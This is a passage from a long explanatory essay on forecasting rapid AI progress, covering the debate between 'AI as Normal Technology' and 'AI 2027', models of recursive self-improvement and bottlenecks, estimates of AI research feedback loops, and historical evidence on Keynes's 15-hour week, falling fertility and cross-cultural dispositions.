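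A restriction that Anthropic announced in June 2026 shows how hard it can be to tell restraint from competition. Anthropic, which develops the AI model Claude, said that recent models could speed up their own development. It had therefore made Claude less effective at helping people build frontier language models, for instance at designing the chips or the training systems. The restriction looks like an attempt to slow progress, but Anthropic's terms already forbade customers to use Claude to develop competing models, so it also protects the company's business. The AI researcher Jeremy Howard, quoted in Willison (2026), argued that a company calling for a slowdown while it has the best model should make sure that its own staff can't use that model. Someone who expected AI companies to race each other could also have predicted this restriction.

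### When machines do the adopting

The most serious objection to the normal-technology view is that people limit the pace of adoption only while they are the ones adopting. An AI developer can use a new model to help build the next one straight away, without first having to sell it to a cautious hospital. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company is delegating a growing share of AI development to AI systems and that this is speeding up its work. It adds that a system able to design and build its own successor does not yet exist and is not inevitable, but could arrive sooner than most institutions are prepared for. Anthropic has a commercial interest in seeming close to such a breakthrough, though it is also in a better position than most to know how close it is.

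Narayanan and Kapoor reply that self-improvement wouldn't remove the bottlenecks that matter. A system that improved its own design would still need clinical trial results or a licence to practise medicine. They also think AI will take over AI research gradually, since developers already rely on it heavily. They add in a footnote to their guide that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI achieves recursive self-improvement.

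*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply from the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, disputes six claims made in *AI as Normal Technology*. The first two are that advanced AI will spread slowly once it exists and that there are strict limits on how fast it can progress.

AI could spread quickly through new firms run by machines. Factory owners took decades to benefit from electricity, partly because their existing factories had the wrong layout and their workers were trained for it. Somebody building a new factory after 1920 could copy a layout designed for electricity. Similarly, an established accountancy firm might take ten years to work out which jobs it can safely give to AI, but a firm with no human staff wouldn't have to retrain anybody or replace old habits. If the new firm were cheaper and good enough, clients could move to it even if the older firm never adopted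 AI.

Such a firm would escape only some of the slow stages. It would still need customers who trusted it. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that organisations give a system important decisions only after it has done well at less important ones, and clients might treat a machine-run accountant the same way. The law might require a licensed human to sign the accounts. A machine-run drug company would still have to wait for its trials. If machines did most of the adopting, the time people take to learn new ways of working would matter much less, and the pace would depend more on physical delays and on what customers and governments would permit. A forecast could still draw on human behaviour, but the history of how quickly offices took up computers would no longer be a good guide.

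### Where the two sides agree

In November 2025 the two groups published a joint essay in the magazine Asterisk, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025), which lists eleven points of agreement. The most important concerns "strong AGI", by which they mean AI that can do virtually everything the best humans can do, including learning and adapting to new situations, but faster and more cheaply. Both groups agree that AI will be broadly a normal technology until strong AGI exists, and that strong AGI will not be normal at all if somebody develops and deploys it within the next decade.

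We therefore can't tell from the adoption figures which side is right. *AI 2027* also predicts that firms will hand over tasks slowly at first, as they come to trust the machines and build the systems needed to use them. A quarter of firms using AI in October 2026 is roughly consistent with both views.

They agree about other near-term evidence too. All of them thought that AI might match or beat human experts on most existing benchmarks by 2027 or 2028, and that strong AGI would probably not arrive before 2029. The *AI 2027* team held the second view only narrowly, with median dates for strong AGI of 2030, 2033 and 2035.

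The disagreement is about whether strong AGI can be developed in a laboratory. Narayanan and Kapoor think that building it would require long experience of work in the real world, which would limit the pace. *AI 2027* predicts rapid progress once AI has fully automated AI research, and gives some weight to benchmarks that test how close this is. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that a high score on such a benchmark shows that a machine can do the job.

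Narayanan and Kapoor have said fairly clearly what would count against their view. They accept that it will have failed or stopped being useful if strong AGI is developed and deployed within the decade. They also call the speed at which people adopt new AI applications a key measure, because regulators might be too late if AI spread quickly through high-stakes work. An impressive new model wouldn't change their minds. They were puzzled when people disappointed by OpenAI's GPT-5 began to agree with them, since they had never argued that progress in AI would stall.

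The joint essay gives no equally clear test for the view in *AI 2027*. When the forecasters published that scenario in April 2025, their medians were 2028, 2031 and 2031. By November, events and improvements to their model had moved all three to later dates. But a later date is compatible with the same account of what happens when it arrives. It would be more damaging to that account if AI took over nearly all the work of AI research and progress hardly sped up, because researchers were still waiting for something the machines couldn't provide.

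## How fast change could become

The two groups disagree partly about a feedback loop that Yudkowsky illustrated in the 1990s. Imagine researchers who run on computers and whose job is to make computers faster. They take two years to double the speed. They then think twice as fast, so their next two years of work take only one year by the calendar, and the two after that take six months. The total time is

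2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years.

Infinitely many doublings fit into those four years, so by the end the computers would be infinitely fast.

This assumes that every doubling takes the same amount of research, but people usually make the easiest improvements first. Suppose instead that each doubling takes k times as much research as the one before. Because the researchers have also become twice as fast, it takes k/2 times as long. As long as k is below 2, the total time is

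2/(1 − k/2) years.

If k is 1.5, the doublings take 2 years, 1.5 years, 1.125 years and so on, for a total of 8 years. If k is 2, the extra difficulty cancels the extra speed, so every doubling takes 2 years, which is ordinary exponential growth. If k is 3, the doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 years, and progress slows down even though the researchers keep getting faster. An explosion is therefore possible even if research becomes steadily harder, provided the researchers' speed grows faster than the difficulty.

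### Hanson's objections

Hanson quoted Yudkowsky's example in the 1998 email discussion in which Finney and colleagues argued with Vinge. He called it the closest thing he had seen to a coherent argument for explosive economic growth, but he doubted that progress depends on research capacity in this way. If twice as many people worked on computer hardware next year, he wouldn't expect the doubling time to halve, because the number of people working on it had grown over the previous half century and the doubling time had not shrunk in proportion. Sullivan added that engineers had long used each generation of chips to design the next, and he saw no reason why continuing to do so should make growth explosive rather than exponential.

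Yudkowsky replied that he had meant the example as an illustration of positive feedback, not as a technical argument. He conceded that it didn't describe a plausible situation, since nothing justified assuming the doublings would continue forever. He still thought it understated the speed, because it left out new kinds of hardware and any improvement in the quality of thought. He guessed that the singularity would come between one hour and one year after somebody built a machine with superhuman scientific ability. The longer period is almost 9,000 times the shorter, so the idea of positive feedback evidently did little to narrow his estimate of the speed.

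In a later essay, *Sustained Strong Recursion*, Yudkowsky took a position close to Hanson's on human engineers. He guessed that giving Intel's engineers far better computers would shorten the doubling time of their chips from eighteen months to perhaps seventeen, because computing speed wasn't what limited their research. His example from the 1990s was different because the researchers were themselves computers. Hanson's evidence came entirely from human researchers, so it couldn't show what would happen if machines replaced them, but it did show that doubling research capacity doesn't necessarily double progress.

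### Curves that reach infinity

The same reasoning works for quantities that grow smoothly, such as the size of an economy. Call the quantity Y and suppose that

dY/dt = aY^(1+b),

where a and b are constants. Dividing both sides by Y shows that the growth rate is aY^b. If b is zero, the growth rate never changes and growth is exponential. If b is negative, growth slows as Y gets larger. If b is positive, growth is hyperbolic, meaning that the rate rises with the size already reached, and Y becomes infinite after

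1/(b × initial growth rate) years.

This is 1/(0.5 × 0.03), or about 67 years, for an economy that is growing by 3 per cent a year, with b equal to 0.5. The first doubling takes about 19.5 years, the second 14 and the third 10. Each takes about 0.71 times as long as the last, as it would in Yudkowsky's example if k were about 1.4.

Growth theorists have mostly avoided equations with a positive b. Sandberg describes a model whose designers ruled out infinite knowledge in finite time from the start and concluded that only exponential growth was possible.

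History gives some reason to take a positive b seriously. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a hyperbola to two thousand years of world population estimates. In their formula, population roughly doubles each time the time left until Friday, 13 November 2026 halves, and it becomes infinite on that date. Actual population fell far short of the formula, at a little over 8 billion a month before that date.

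The economist Michael Kremer suggested an explanation in 1993 for why population had followed such a curve for so long. In his model, more people have more ideas, so technology improves at a rate proportional to the number of people. Better technology feeds more people, so population grows until output per person falls to the subsistence level. A population twice as large therefore grows twice as fast. Kremer also had evidence that didn't depend on estimates of world population. When rising seas separated the world's inhabited regions at the end of the last ice age, the larger regions started with more people. By 1500 the larger regions were also more densely populated, with the Old World first, followed by the Americas, Australia and Tasmania.

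In 2020 David Roodman fitted a hyperbolic model with random shocks to estimates of world output over twelve thousand years. The model's median date for infinite output was 2047.

All of these fits rely on poor data. Nobody counted the world's population in 5000 BC, and most estimates of early output come from estimates of early population, so the two don't provide independent evidence. The Effective Altruism Forum post *Does economic history point toward a singularity* argues that the early figures are too unreliable to establish a smooth acceleration. The figures also fit a few separate jumps, like those Hanson described.

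The acceleration has also stopped, at least for now. World population growth peaked at about 2 per cent a year in the 1960s and has since fallen below 1 per cent. World economic growth hasn't sped up since then either.

Extrapolation gives different answers depending on how far back the forecaster looks. An investor who expects 3 per cent growth to continue is extending the trend of roughly the last century. Someone who extends the trend of the last ten thousand years expects growth to accelerate and, taking the formula literally, can calculate when the trend must break. Both assume that a past trend will continue. To choose between them, we need to know what produced the old acceleration and why it ended.

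In Kremer's model, the feedback loop depended on people having more surviving children whenever they could feed them. It ended when people began having fewer children as they grew richer. An AI company that grows richer can buy more computers to run more artificial researchers, which might restore the loop even if people don't want more children. Sandberg describes an extended version of the model in which both capital and labour contribute to research, and growth can be explosive even with a fixed population.

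### Thorstad's case against explosive growth

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad includes von Foerster's mistake among his warnings. He accepts for the sake of argument that machines may approach human intelligence, but doubts that intelligence could then keep growing at an accelerating rate.

Thorstad criticises a hyperbolic growth model from Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. In that model, a machine's intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold by 17.9 months, and becomes infinite at 18. By comparison, something that doubled every two years would take twenty years to grow a thousandfold, and something that grew by 2 per cent a year would take almost 350. Thorstad regards the claim that such growth would be sustained as extraordinary, so it should start with a low probability and needs correspondingly strong evidence. A short period of rapid growth isn't enough,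 since many things grow quickly for a while and then level off.

He also argues that good ideas become harder to find, comparing research to fishing in a deep pond where the easy fish near the surface are caught first. A billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, led to more than forty approved drugs in the 1950s but less than one by the 2000s. Moore's law, the doubling of computer hardware's capacity every two years, continued from 1971 to 2014 only because the industry kept spending more on research as its productivity fell eighteenfold.

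The figures for chips support Thorstad less than they seem to. Capacity doubled about 21 times in those 43 years, while the research effort needed to keep up that pace grew eighteenfold. Each doubling therefore took about 14 per cent more effort than the last, a k of only 1.14. If the chip designers had been programs that sped up along with their chips, each doubling would have taken little more than half as long as the one before. Moore's law held steady instead of accelerating because the designers were people and because new chips also need new factories. The chip figures are good evidence that research gets harder, but not that it gets harder quickly enough to prevent an explosion.

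Thorstad's drug figures are harder to answer, because much of the cost of developing a drug comes from trials that a faster researcher would still have to run. Many forecasters also think Moore's law has already ended or will end this decade, so a loop that relied on better chips might soon run out of improvements.

Intelligence has no natural unit, so whether it grows "exponentially" depends on how we choose to measure it. Sceptics also point out that ability often grows much more slowly than the resources behind it. Ratings of chess programs, for example, rose in nearly a straight line for more than thirty years while computing power grew exponentially. But in the Elo system, every extra 400 points multiplies by ten the ratio of points a player can expect to win to points they can expect to concede, so a straight line in ratings is exponential growth in that ratio. A more useful question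 is how much further research a given improvement makes possible, which we can at least try to measure.

### When one input runs short

Suppose that progress requires two inputs, A and B, such as ideas and the experiments that test them, and that output is

2AB/(A + B).

If inputs A and B both start at 1, output is 1. Raising A to 4 increases output to 1.6, and raising it to 100 increases output to 1.98. Even if A becomes infinite, output only doubles, because all the delay then comes from B.

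*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) applies nearly the same formula to AI development. If training a model involves two computing processes whose costs add together, and AI can improve only one of them, progress comes in a spurt and then stalls. Some improvements also have low limits. For example, code that already runs at 50 per cent efficiency can become at most twice as efficient.

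The size of the spurt depends on how much of the work the machines can take over. In the formula above, A and B account for equal shares of the original cost. If A accounted for 99 per cent of it, making A free would allow a hundredfold increase before B stopped further progress. A bottleneck is therefore a stronger argument against infinite growth than against drastic change.

Economists who have reviewed the arguments disagree mostly about how easily machines could replace the scarce inputs. In 2023, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu assessed nine objections to the idea that AI could make the economy grow about ten times as fast as it does now. They thought most were unlikely to be decisive. They found such growth plausible if AI could broadly substitute for human labour, but thought that high confidence in it was unwarranted. Philip Trammell and Anton Korinek concluded from a range of growth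 models that AI would generally speed up growth by replacing labour in production, and even more so by producing new ideas. Chad Jones has recently given more weight to "weak links", the tasks that hold back the rest when they improve slowly.

Physics would eventually stop an explosion. Sandberg points out that even a civilisation expanding at the speed of light would reach a volume that grew only with the cube of time, and exponential growth eventually overtakes any cube. He also cites a limit on how much information matter can store, around 10⁴³ bits for a one-kilogram system a metre in size. These limits are too high to matter much for a forecast of the next few decades, but electricity might run short much sooner. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) that the largest AI training runs could grow about another 10,000-fold before power and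 other constraints stopped the growth, probably within a decade.

### Measuring the loop

AI developers could also improve their systems without new hardware. In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson ask what would happen if AI took over all research on AI software while computing power stayed fixed. More efficient software would let the same computers run more artificial researchers, which would improve the software further.

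This is Yudkowsky's loop with software in place of chips, so the outcome again depends on whether k is above or below 2. Eth and Davidson estimate how many times software doubles in efficiency when the total research done on it doubles. One doubling means k is 2, and more doublings mean a lower k. For image recognition, the research group Epoch AI estimated 1.4 doublings, with a range from 0.8 to 2.4. That makes k about 1.6, with a range from 1.3 to 2.4. For computer chess, the central estimate was 0.8 doublings, which makes k about 2.4 and would mean a slowdown.

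Software improved in the past while computing power was growing quickly, and researchers used much of that power for experiments. With a fixed amount of computing power, they might find improvements harder to make. Eth and Davidson adjust for this and for gains that the efficiency figures leave out, which changes their best guess to 0.5 to 2, or a k between 1.4 and 4. They think the months needed to train each new model would probably delay an explosion rather than prevent it, because developers could use part of each efficiency gain to shorten the next training run.

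Suppose the first doubling after full automation takes a month. If k is 1.4, the doublings get shorter so quickly that the formula reaches infinity in less than four months. If k is 4, each doubling takes twice as long as the last, so software improves eightfold in seven months and the next doubling takes another eight months. Eth and Davidson calculate that a k of about 2.7 would bring a thirtyfold improvement in just under a year. That year could still be very disruptive, even though progress would be slowing throughout.

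Steady exponential growth seems the least likely result, since k would have to be exactly 2, but Eth and Davidson suggest that people might keep it close to that value. They would put up barriers when progress felt too fast and remove them when it felt too slow, much as governments tightened and relaxed restrictions during the Covid pandemic. Cunningham and colleagues report that local opposition already led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026. If public reactions controlled the pace, studying voters would help forecasters predict it more than studying algorithms would.

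Cunningham and colleagues tried to measure whether the loop is already strong enough to sustain an acceleration without more staff or more computing power. They measured the ability of AI models on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. The calculation has three steps:

1. Research effort on AI and the efficiency of its algorithms have both roughly tripled each year, so tripling the effort seems to triple the efficiency.
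2. Tripling efficiency raises a model's score by about 7 points.
3. For the loop to sustain itself, those 7 points must triple research effort again. This requires each point to add roughly 15 per cent.

They then estimated how much each point adds now. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when studies hadn't clearly shown that AI made engineers more productive. Anthropic staff surveyed in 2026 said that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9 per cent per point, well below 15 per cent. At that rate, 7 more points would raise research effort by about 85 per cent, less than the tripling the loop requires.

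Cunningham and colleagues point out that the staff probably overestimated their gains, so the loop may be weaker than this. But the calculation is also very sensitive to its first step. The paper lists estimates of how fast algorithms improve, ranging from less than threefold to tenfold a year. If efficiency grew tenfold while research effort tripled, the threshold would fall to about 7 per cent per point, and the 9 per cent would exceed it. Research effort has probably been growing faster than that recently, which would raise the threshold again. In a note published by METR (2026), the AI-testing organisation where Cunningham works, two of the economists called their calibration "very loose" and wrote that they couldn't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

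Anthropic reported in September 2026 that it had seen no sustained doubling of its pace of progress. This is consistent with its staff's claim about their productivity if other inputs limit progress. In the bottleneck formula, a fourfold increase in one input raises output by only 60 per cent.

AI companies are using their own products more. According to Cunningham and colleagues, OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing devoted to running coding agents had grown a hundredfold in six months. A chart from OpenAI that Willison describes shows the median researcher's daily spending on AI rising from almost nothing in February 2026 to about $600 in late August. Neither figure measures how much faster research has become. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an agent to a robot that helps to pick apples and has so far picked only the low-hanging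 ones.

METR has compared AI agents with people on one research problem, a contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. People had made training 33 times faster through 82 improvements. By the end, each further 1 per cent gain in speed took an estimated 16 hours of human work, mostly on ideas that failed. METR gave six AI models an already highly optimised version to improve and let each spend up to $10,000. According to The Decoder, a news site about AI, they made only small contributions. This result fits the apple-picking comparison, but it comes from a single task on a very small model, and the AI models started when few easy improvements were left.

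Observers might not notice when the loop of AI self-improvement became strong enough to cause an explosion in progress. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) describes the loop's strength with a reproduction number, like the one epidemiologists use for a disease. At 0.5, an improvement leads to another half as large, then one a quarter as large, until the effect dies out. Above 1, the effects grow with each cycle. The number can pass 1 before anyone sees progress speed up, since the first few cycles add little. Progress can also be very fast while the number is below 1, for example because companies are buying more chips. A forecaster who watches only the speed of progress could therefore miss the start of an explosion, or think one had begun when the cause was higher spending.

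Even a self-sustaining loop might speed up only some kinds of work. Cunningham and colleagues think acceleration is more likely in tasks where a computer can quickly check the answer, such as programming and mathematics, than in the wider range of abilities that matter for the economy. AI could then improve its own training methods at an accelerating rate while hospitals and building sites changed much more slowly. Such a system's success at mathematics would be weak evidence of how fast the rest of the economy would grow.

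### A century in a decade

Forecasts can fail long before change becomes infinitely fast. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that AI will probably drive a century of technological progress in less than ten years. They estimate that the amount of research AI systems can do is growing about 25-fold a year, counting both the number of copies that companies can run and how efficiently those copies run. Human research effort grows by less than 5 per cent a year. Once AI research effort equals human effort, the total would start to grow at close to the AI rate.

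This argument requires growth in AI to continue until machines can do the work of human researchers, and for some time after that, but it doesn't require a self-sustaining loop. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect bottlenecks to limit acceleration much more in fields that need slow or expensive experiments, such as drug development and particle physics. They may be too confident about the total amount of progress, since a century of progress in mathematics and software would not mean a century of progress in every field.

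One thought experiment compresses the technological and political events of 1925 to 2025 into a tenth of the time to show how the pace would affect decisions. About 200 days would separate the discovery of nuclear fission from the first test of an atomic bomb. The Second World War would last about seven months. The Cuban missile crisis would last 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have 20 minutes to decide how to respond to the Soviet leader's ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the real negotiations, thought that even a 24-hour limit would have led to a much riskier course.

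If everything sped up equally, including people's thoughts and conversations, the same events would happen sooner. But people would still need as long as they do now to read a report, persuade a colleague or recover from a mistake. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare this to living through the last century while awake for an hour and forty minutes a day. AI advisers could help people reach decisions sooner, but many institutions have fixed timetables. At ten times the usual pace, forty years of technological change would occur during a four-year presidential term, and a decade of it between a company's annual shareholder meetings.

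## Whether human dispositions survived earlier upheavals

The thought experiment that speeds up the Cuban missile crisis leaves the people in it unchanged. Kennedy still fears a nuclear war and still doesn't want to look weak. Most forecasts of a rapid transition also rely on motives staying the same. We can test this assumption against the spread of farming and the industrial revolution, which both greatly multiplied what people could produce. If motives survived these changes, someone who understood those motives beforehand should have been able to predict roughly how people would behave afterwards.

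### Keynes and the 15-hour week

In *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930), the economist John Maynard Keynes predicted that in a hundred years living standards in "progressive countries" would be four to eight times higher, and people would need to work only about 15 hours a week.

Keynes made the first prediction by extending a trend, but he based the second on a theory of what people want. He divided human needs into absolute ones, which people feel whatever their neighbours have, and relative ones, which they feel only if satisfying them "lifts us above" other people. He accepted that relative needs might be insatiable, but he thought growth would soon satisfy the absolute ones and that most people would then turn to other things. He expected three hours of work a day to be enough for them. They would still want that much because habits bred into them "for countless generations"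 would not vanish in a few decades.

Keynes was right about output. British output per person in 2011 was already 5.15 times its 1931 level, according to *The 15-Hour Week* (Crafts, 2021). *Work and Consumption in an Era of Unbalanced Technological Advance* (Friedman, 2015) found the United States on course for an eightfold increase by 2029. Keynes had assumed no important wars and no important increase in population. His forecast succeeded even though the Second World War began nine years after he made it and the world's population has since roughly quadrupled.

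Keynes was wrong about work. British men worked about 2,500 hours a year in 1931 and 1,840 in 2011, whereas a 15-hour week would come to 780. Annual hours per worker in Europe and the United States had fallen by almost 30 per cent between 1870 and 1930, as Pecchi and Piga (2008) report in *Revisiting Keynes*, a collection of economists' replies to his essay. Extending that trend from 1931 would have given about 1,550 hours for British men in 2011 and 1,380 in 2031. Those figures are also too low, but Keynes's reasoning about motives led him much further from the truth.

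### Why people kept working

Higher pay lets people afford more time off, but it also makes each hour off cost more in lost earnings. In a passage that Econlib quotes, the economist Richard Freeman argues that the second effect offset the first.

A simple model shows how completely they can cancel out. Suppose someone has T waking hours a week, earns w an hour and receives N a week from property. They choose their working hours h to maximise

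a log(consumption) + (1 − a) log(leisure),

where a measures how much they care about consumption. The best choice is

h = aT − (1 − a)N/w.

If N is zero, w disappears from the formula, so a person whose pay doubles works as long as before. Crafts allows 112 waking hours a week, so a 48-hour week implies that a is about 0.43. Someone with the same tastes and a weekly property income equal to 58 hours' pay would choose to work 15 hours. If that income were equal to 84 hours' pay, they would stop working.

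Gary Becker and Luis Rayo, writing in Pecchi and Piga's collection, think Keynes went wrong by taking English gentlemen as a guide to how everyone would behave when rich. The gentlemen lived on property, but most people who grew rich later would live on wages. They also repeat hearsay that citizens of some Gulf states, whose income comes mostly from oil, work three or four hours a day. If that is true, Keynes described the behaviour of people with unearned income quite accurately. His forecast could still come true, without any change in what people want, if machines did most of the work and people lived on dividends.

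The two effects don't quite cancel. In *Labor Supply in the Past, Present, and Future*, Boppart and Krusell (2016) found that hours worked in 25 countries fell by a little under half a per cent a year between 1870 and 1998. They show that people with unchanging preferences would behave like this if the wish for more leisure slightly outweighed its rising cost in lost wages. If productivity grows by 2 per cent a year while hours fall by 0.4 per cent, an eightfold rise in productivity would shorten a 48-hour week to about 32 hours. Boppart and Krusell conclude that Keynes was right that hours would fall but wildly wrong about how much.

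This doesn't explain why people with five times the income went on wanting more. Becker and Rayo argue that humans evolved to judge what they have against what they had before and what their peers have, so each gain raises the standard for the next. Keynes knew about relative needs but gave them too little weight.

Robert Frank, in the same collection, thinks that few people consciously want to outdo their neighbours, but that standards rise anyway. An acquaintance who had just bought a Lexus told him that he didn't care what his colleagues drove and simply liked the car's quality. Frank asked how people in 1935 would have judged the man's previous car. The man agreed that they would have found it astonishingly fast and quiet, though it had come to seem ordinary to him. If people judge quality by comparison, their demand for it can keep growing without any envy.

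New products also created new wants. Becker and Rayo give the washing machine, television and the mobile phone as examples, and expect demand for medical treatment to grow without limit. Friedman adds that some luxuries become necessities once enough people own them. Nearly half of American households had a telephone by 1930, when people could still do without one.

Friedman doubts that any of this can explain the timing. The American working week fell from 69 hours in 1830 to 47 in 1930 and just under 39 in 1970, then stayed roughly the same for four decades. People had compared themselves with their neighbours and bought new inventions throughout, but the distribution of the gains from growth changed in the 1970s. The median American family's income rose by 2.8 per cent a year from 1947 to 1973, but by only 0.3 per cent a year from 1973 to 2012. At the average rate for the whole period,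 it would reach about three and a half times its starting level in a century, which is below Keynes's range. On this account, most Americans stopped cutting their hours because they never became as rich as Keynes expected.

Unequal gains fit the American dates well, but they don't explain the behaviour of the people who did gain. Those people should have cut their hours most, yet Freeman reports that high earners in the United States now work longer than low earners, reversing the old pattern. British time diaries that Crafts cites show a similar reversal. In 1974 highly educated men did 320 minutes of paid work a day and the least educated did 356. By 2014 the figures were 332 and 318. Boppart and Krusell question whether there was a halt to explain. They find that hours per American worker kept falling after 1970, but more slowly, and that hours per adult held steady because more people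 took jobs.

Differences between rich countries suggest that motives alone explain very little about working hours. Between 1985 and 2016, average annual working hours fell by 16 per cent in Germany and 3 per cent in the United States, according to JILPT's *Average annual hours actually worked per person in employment* (2026). Joseph Stiglitz suggests in Pecchi and Piga's volume that advertising and experience may have taught Americans to value consumption and Europeans to value leisure. But taxes, unions and holiday laws also differ between the two countries, so we needn't assume that Germans and Americans want different things.

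Keynes also looks less mistaken if we count whole lifetimes. Crafts calculates that a 20-year-old British man could expect 4.7 years of retirement in 1931 and 16.4 years in 2011. His expected lifetime hours outside paid work and sleep rose by 58 per cent. Crafts estimates that a 15-hour week, combined with retirement at 65 and the life expectancy that experts forecast in the 1930s, would have raised those hours by only 53 per cent. But men now spend more of those hours on housework, and leisure alone rose by 42 per cent, less than the 56 per cent implied by Keynes's forecast. These comparisons depend on guesses about Keynes's assumptions, but they show that people took much of their extra leisure at the end of life, and had to work to save for it.

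Nearly all these explanations rely on motives that Keynes had already named. His list was good, but he misjudged the motives' relative strength, which he couldn't have learned from the list. The record of how people had responded to earlier pay rises would have given him a better idea.

### Why richer parents had fewer children

In 1798 Thomas Malthus argued that people who could feed more children would have more, until population growth used up the extra food. Earlier English history gives him some support, since marriages tended to become more common when real wages rose. After industrialisation the relationship reversed, so his rule would have predicted change in the wrong direction. Women in England and Wales had nearly five children each in the 1870s and fewer than two by the 1930s, although they were much richer. The world average has fallen from about five in the early 1960s to less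 than half that.

Parents began having fewer children either because they wanted them less or because children came to cost them more. Becker and other economists have mostly argued that costs rose. Children who would once have worked on the farm at seven now spend many years in education, and a mother who can earn a good wage gives up more by staying at home. Fewer children die, so parents also need fewer births to have the same number of surviving children, but this can't fully explain the decline because the number of surviving children fell too.

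We can express both explanations in one formula. Let w be what a couple could earn over their lives if they never stopped working, and γ the share of it they are willing to devote to children. Each child costs p in food and clothing, and also takes up a fraction φ of the couple's potential earnings in care and schooling. The number of children is then

n = γw/(p + φw).

Suppose γ is 0.3, w is 100, p is 2 and φ is 0.04. The couple has 5 children. If their potential earnings double, they have 6, as Malthus would expect. If earnings instead rise to 1,000 while schooling and better jobs for women raise φ to 0.15, the number falls to 2, although the couple's taste for children, γ, hasn't changed. Leaving φ at 0.04 and lowering γ to 0.084 would give the same result, so anyone who knows only incomes and births can't tell whether φ or γ changed.

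The two explanations lead to very different forecasts. If machines took over enough care and teaching to bring φ back to 0.04, families in this example would grow to about 7 children if costs had caused the fall in births, but would stay at 2 if changing tastes had caused it. The real effect would surely be smaller, but someone forecasting population after superintelligence would need to know which explanation is closer to the truth.

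Some of the evidence is hard to explain by costs alone. Births began to fall in France in the late eighteenth century, before the country industrialised and about a century before they fell in England. In Belgium, the decline reached French-speaking villages earlier than Dutch-speaking ones a few kilometres away with similar economies. In Brazil, the economists Eliana La Ferrara, Alberto Chong and Suzanne Duryea studied the spread of a television network whose soap operas showed very small families. Most of the leading female characters under 50 had no children. When the network's signal reached an area, the chance that a woman there gave birth in a given year fell by about 5 per cent, comparable to the effect of an extra year or two of schooling.

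A television signal doesn't make children more expensive, and it may not have changed any basic motive either. Viewers who had always wanted their neighbours' respect could have learned that they would no longer lose it by having a small family. Both costs and norms probably contributed to the fall in births. A forecaster who knew only that people wanted children and approval would also have needed to know what people would have to give up for each, and what they would come to approve of.

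### What foragers and farmers have in common

Nobody recorded what people wanted before farming, so researchers compare recent foraging and small farming societies. These are an imperfect substitute because they have long histories of their own and many trade with their neighbours. But they differ enough from one another, and from industrial countries, to show which dispositions depend on a particular way of life.

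Several dispositions appear almost everywhere. In 2019 the anthropologist Oliver Curry and two colleagues searched ethnographic records of 60 societies for moral judgements about seven kinds of cooperation, among them helping kin, returning favours and deferring to superiors. Of the 962 judgements they found, 961 were favourable. The exception came from the Chuuk islands in the Pacific, where people could admire someone for stealing openly because it showed that he wasn't afraid. Ethnographers may more readily notice behaviour that makes sense to them, but only a very strong bias could produce a result this uniform.

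Evidence on status is more indirect. In 2016, Christopher von Rueden and Adrian Jaeggi combined studies of men in 33 non-industrial societies and found that higher-status men tended to have more surviving children or other reproductive advantages. The correlation was modest, at 0.19, but it was no weaker among foragers, who have few possessions to compete over. The correlation doesn't measure how much anyone wanted status, but it is a reason to expect that evolution would have favoured wanting it.

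People act on these shared dispositions in very different ways. Around the end of the 1990s, Joseph Henrich and colleagues ran the same experiment in 15 small-scale societies, including foragers, herders and small farmers. They anonymously paired people from the same community and gave one person in each pair a sum worth roughly a day's wages or more. That person offered the other a share. If the other accepted, they divided the money as offered, and if not, neither got anything. If both players cared only about money, the second would accept any offer above zero, so the first would offer as little as possible.

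People didn't behave like that in any of the 15 societies. But average offers ranged from 26 per cent among the Machiguenga of the Peruvian Amazon to 58 per cent in Lamalera, an Indonesian village whose people hunt whales in large crews and divide the catch by detailed rules. University students in rich countries usually offer between 40 and 50 per cent. The Machiguenga refused only one offer, although most were low. The Au and the Gnau of Papua New Guinea often refused offers of more than half. In those societies, accepting a large gift puts the receiver in the giver's debt.

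Offers tended to be higher in societies where people traded more in markets and where making a living required more cooperation outside the family. These two features accounted for about half to two thirds of the variation between groups, depending on the analysis. An individual's age, sex or wealth predicted very little. The samples were small, often a few dozen people, so the exact figures aren't reliable. Even so, the experiment suggests that a forecaster can expect people to care about fairness after an upheaval, but would need to study their new institutions to guess what they will consider fair.

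Patience seems to depend on circumstances too. When Gul Deniz Salali and Andrea Migliano offered BaYaka foragers in the Congo a choice between one stock cube now and five the next day, those living in forest camps were more likely to take the single cube than those who had moved to a town. The reason may be sharing more than any difference in preferences. In a camp where people expect you to share whatever you have, five cubes tomorrow may not be worth much more to you than one today.

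Even the family takes different forms. Of about 1,200 societies in George Murdock's *Ethnographic Atlas*, around 85 per cent allowed a man to have several wives, and four allowed a woman to have several husbands. Parents everywhere favour their children, but we can't predict from that alone who inherits when a man has three wives.

### Are tastes fixed?

In a 1977 paper, *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*, the economists George Stigler and Gary Becker proposed, as a general rule, treating tastes as stable over time and much the same from one person to the next. If behaviour changes, they argued, economists should look for a change in prices, incomes or skills. They objected that changing tastes are too easy an explanation. If someone buys more umbrellas, we can always say that they have come to like umbrellas more, but then we don't ask whether it has been raining.

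To defend the rule, Stigler and Becker had to explain cases where tastes seem to change. People who listen to a lot of classical music, for example, usually come to enjoy it more. Stigler and Becker replied that people want records and concert tickets only as a means to musical enjoyment, which they produce from music, time and an ability to appreciate it. Listening builds up that ability, so an hour of music yields more enjoyment than it used to, even though the wish for enjoyment stays the same. They gave similar accounts of addiction, habit, advertising and fashion.

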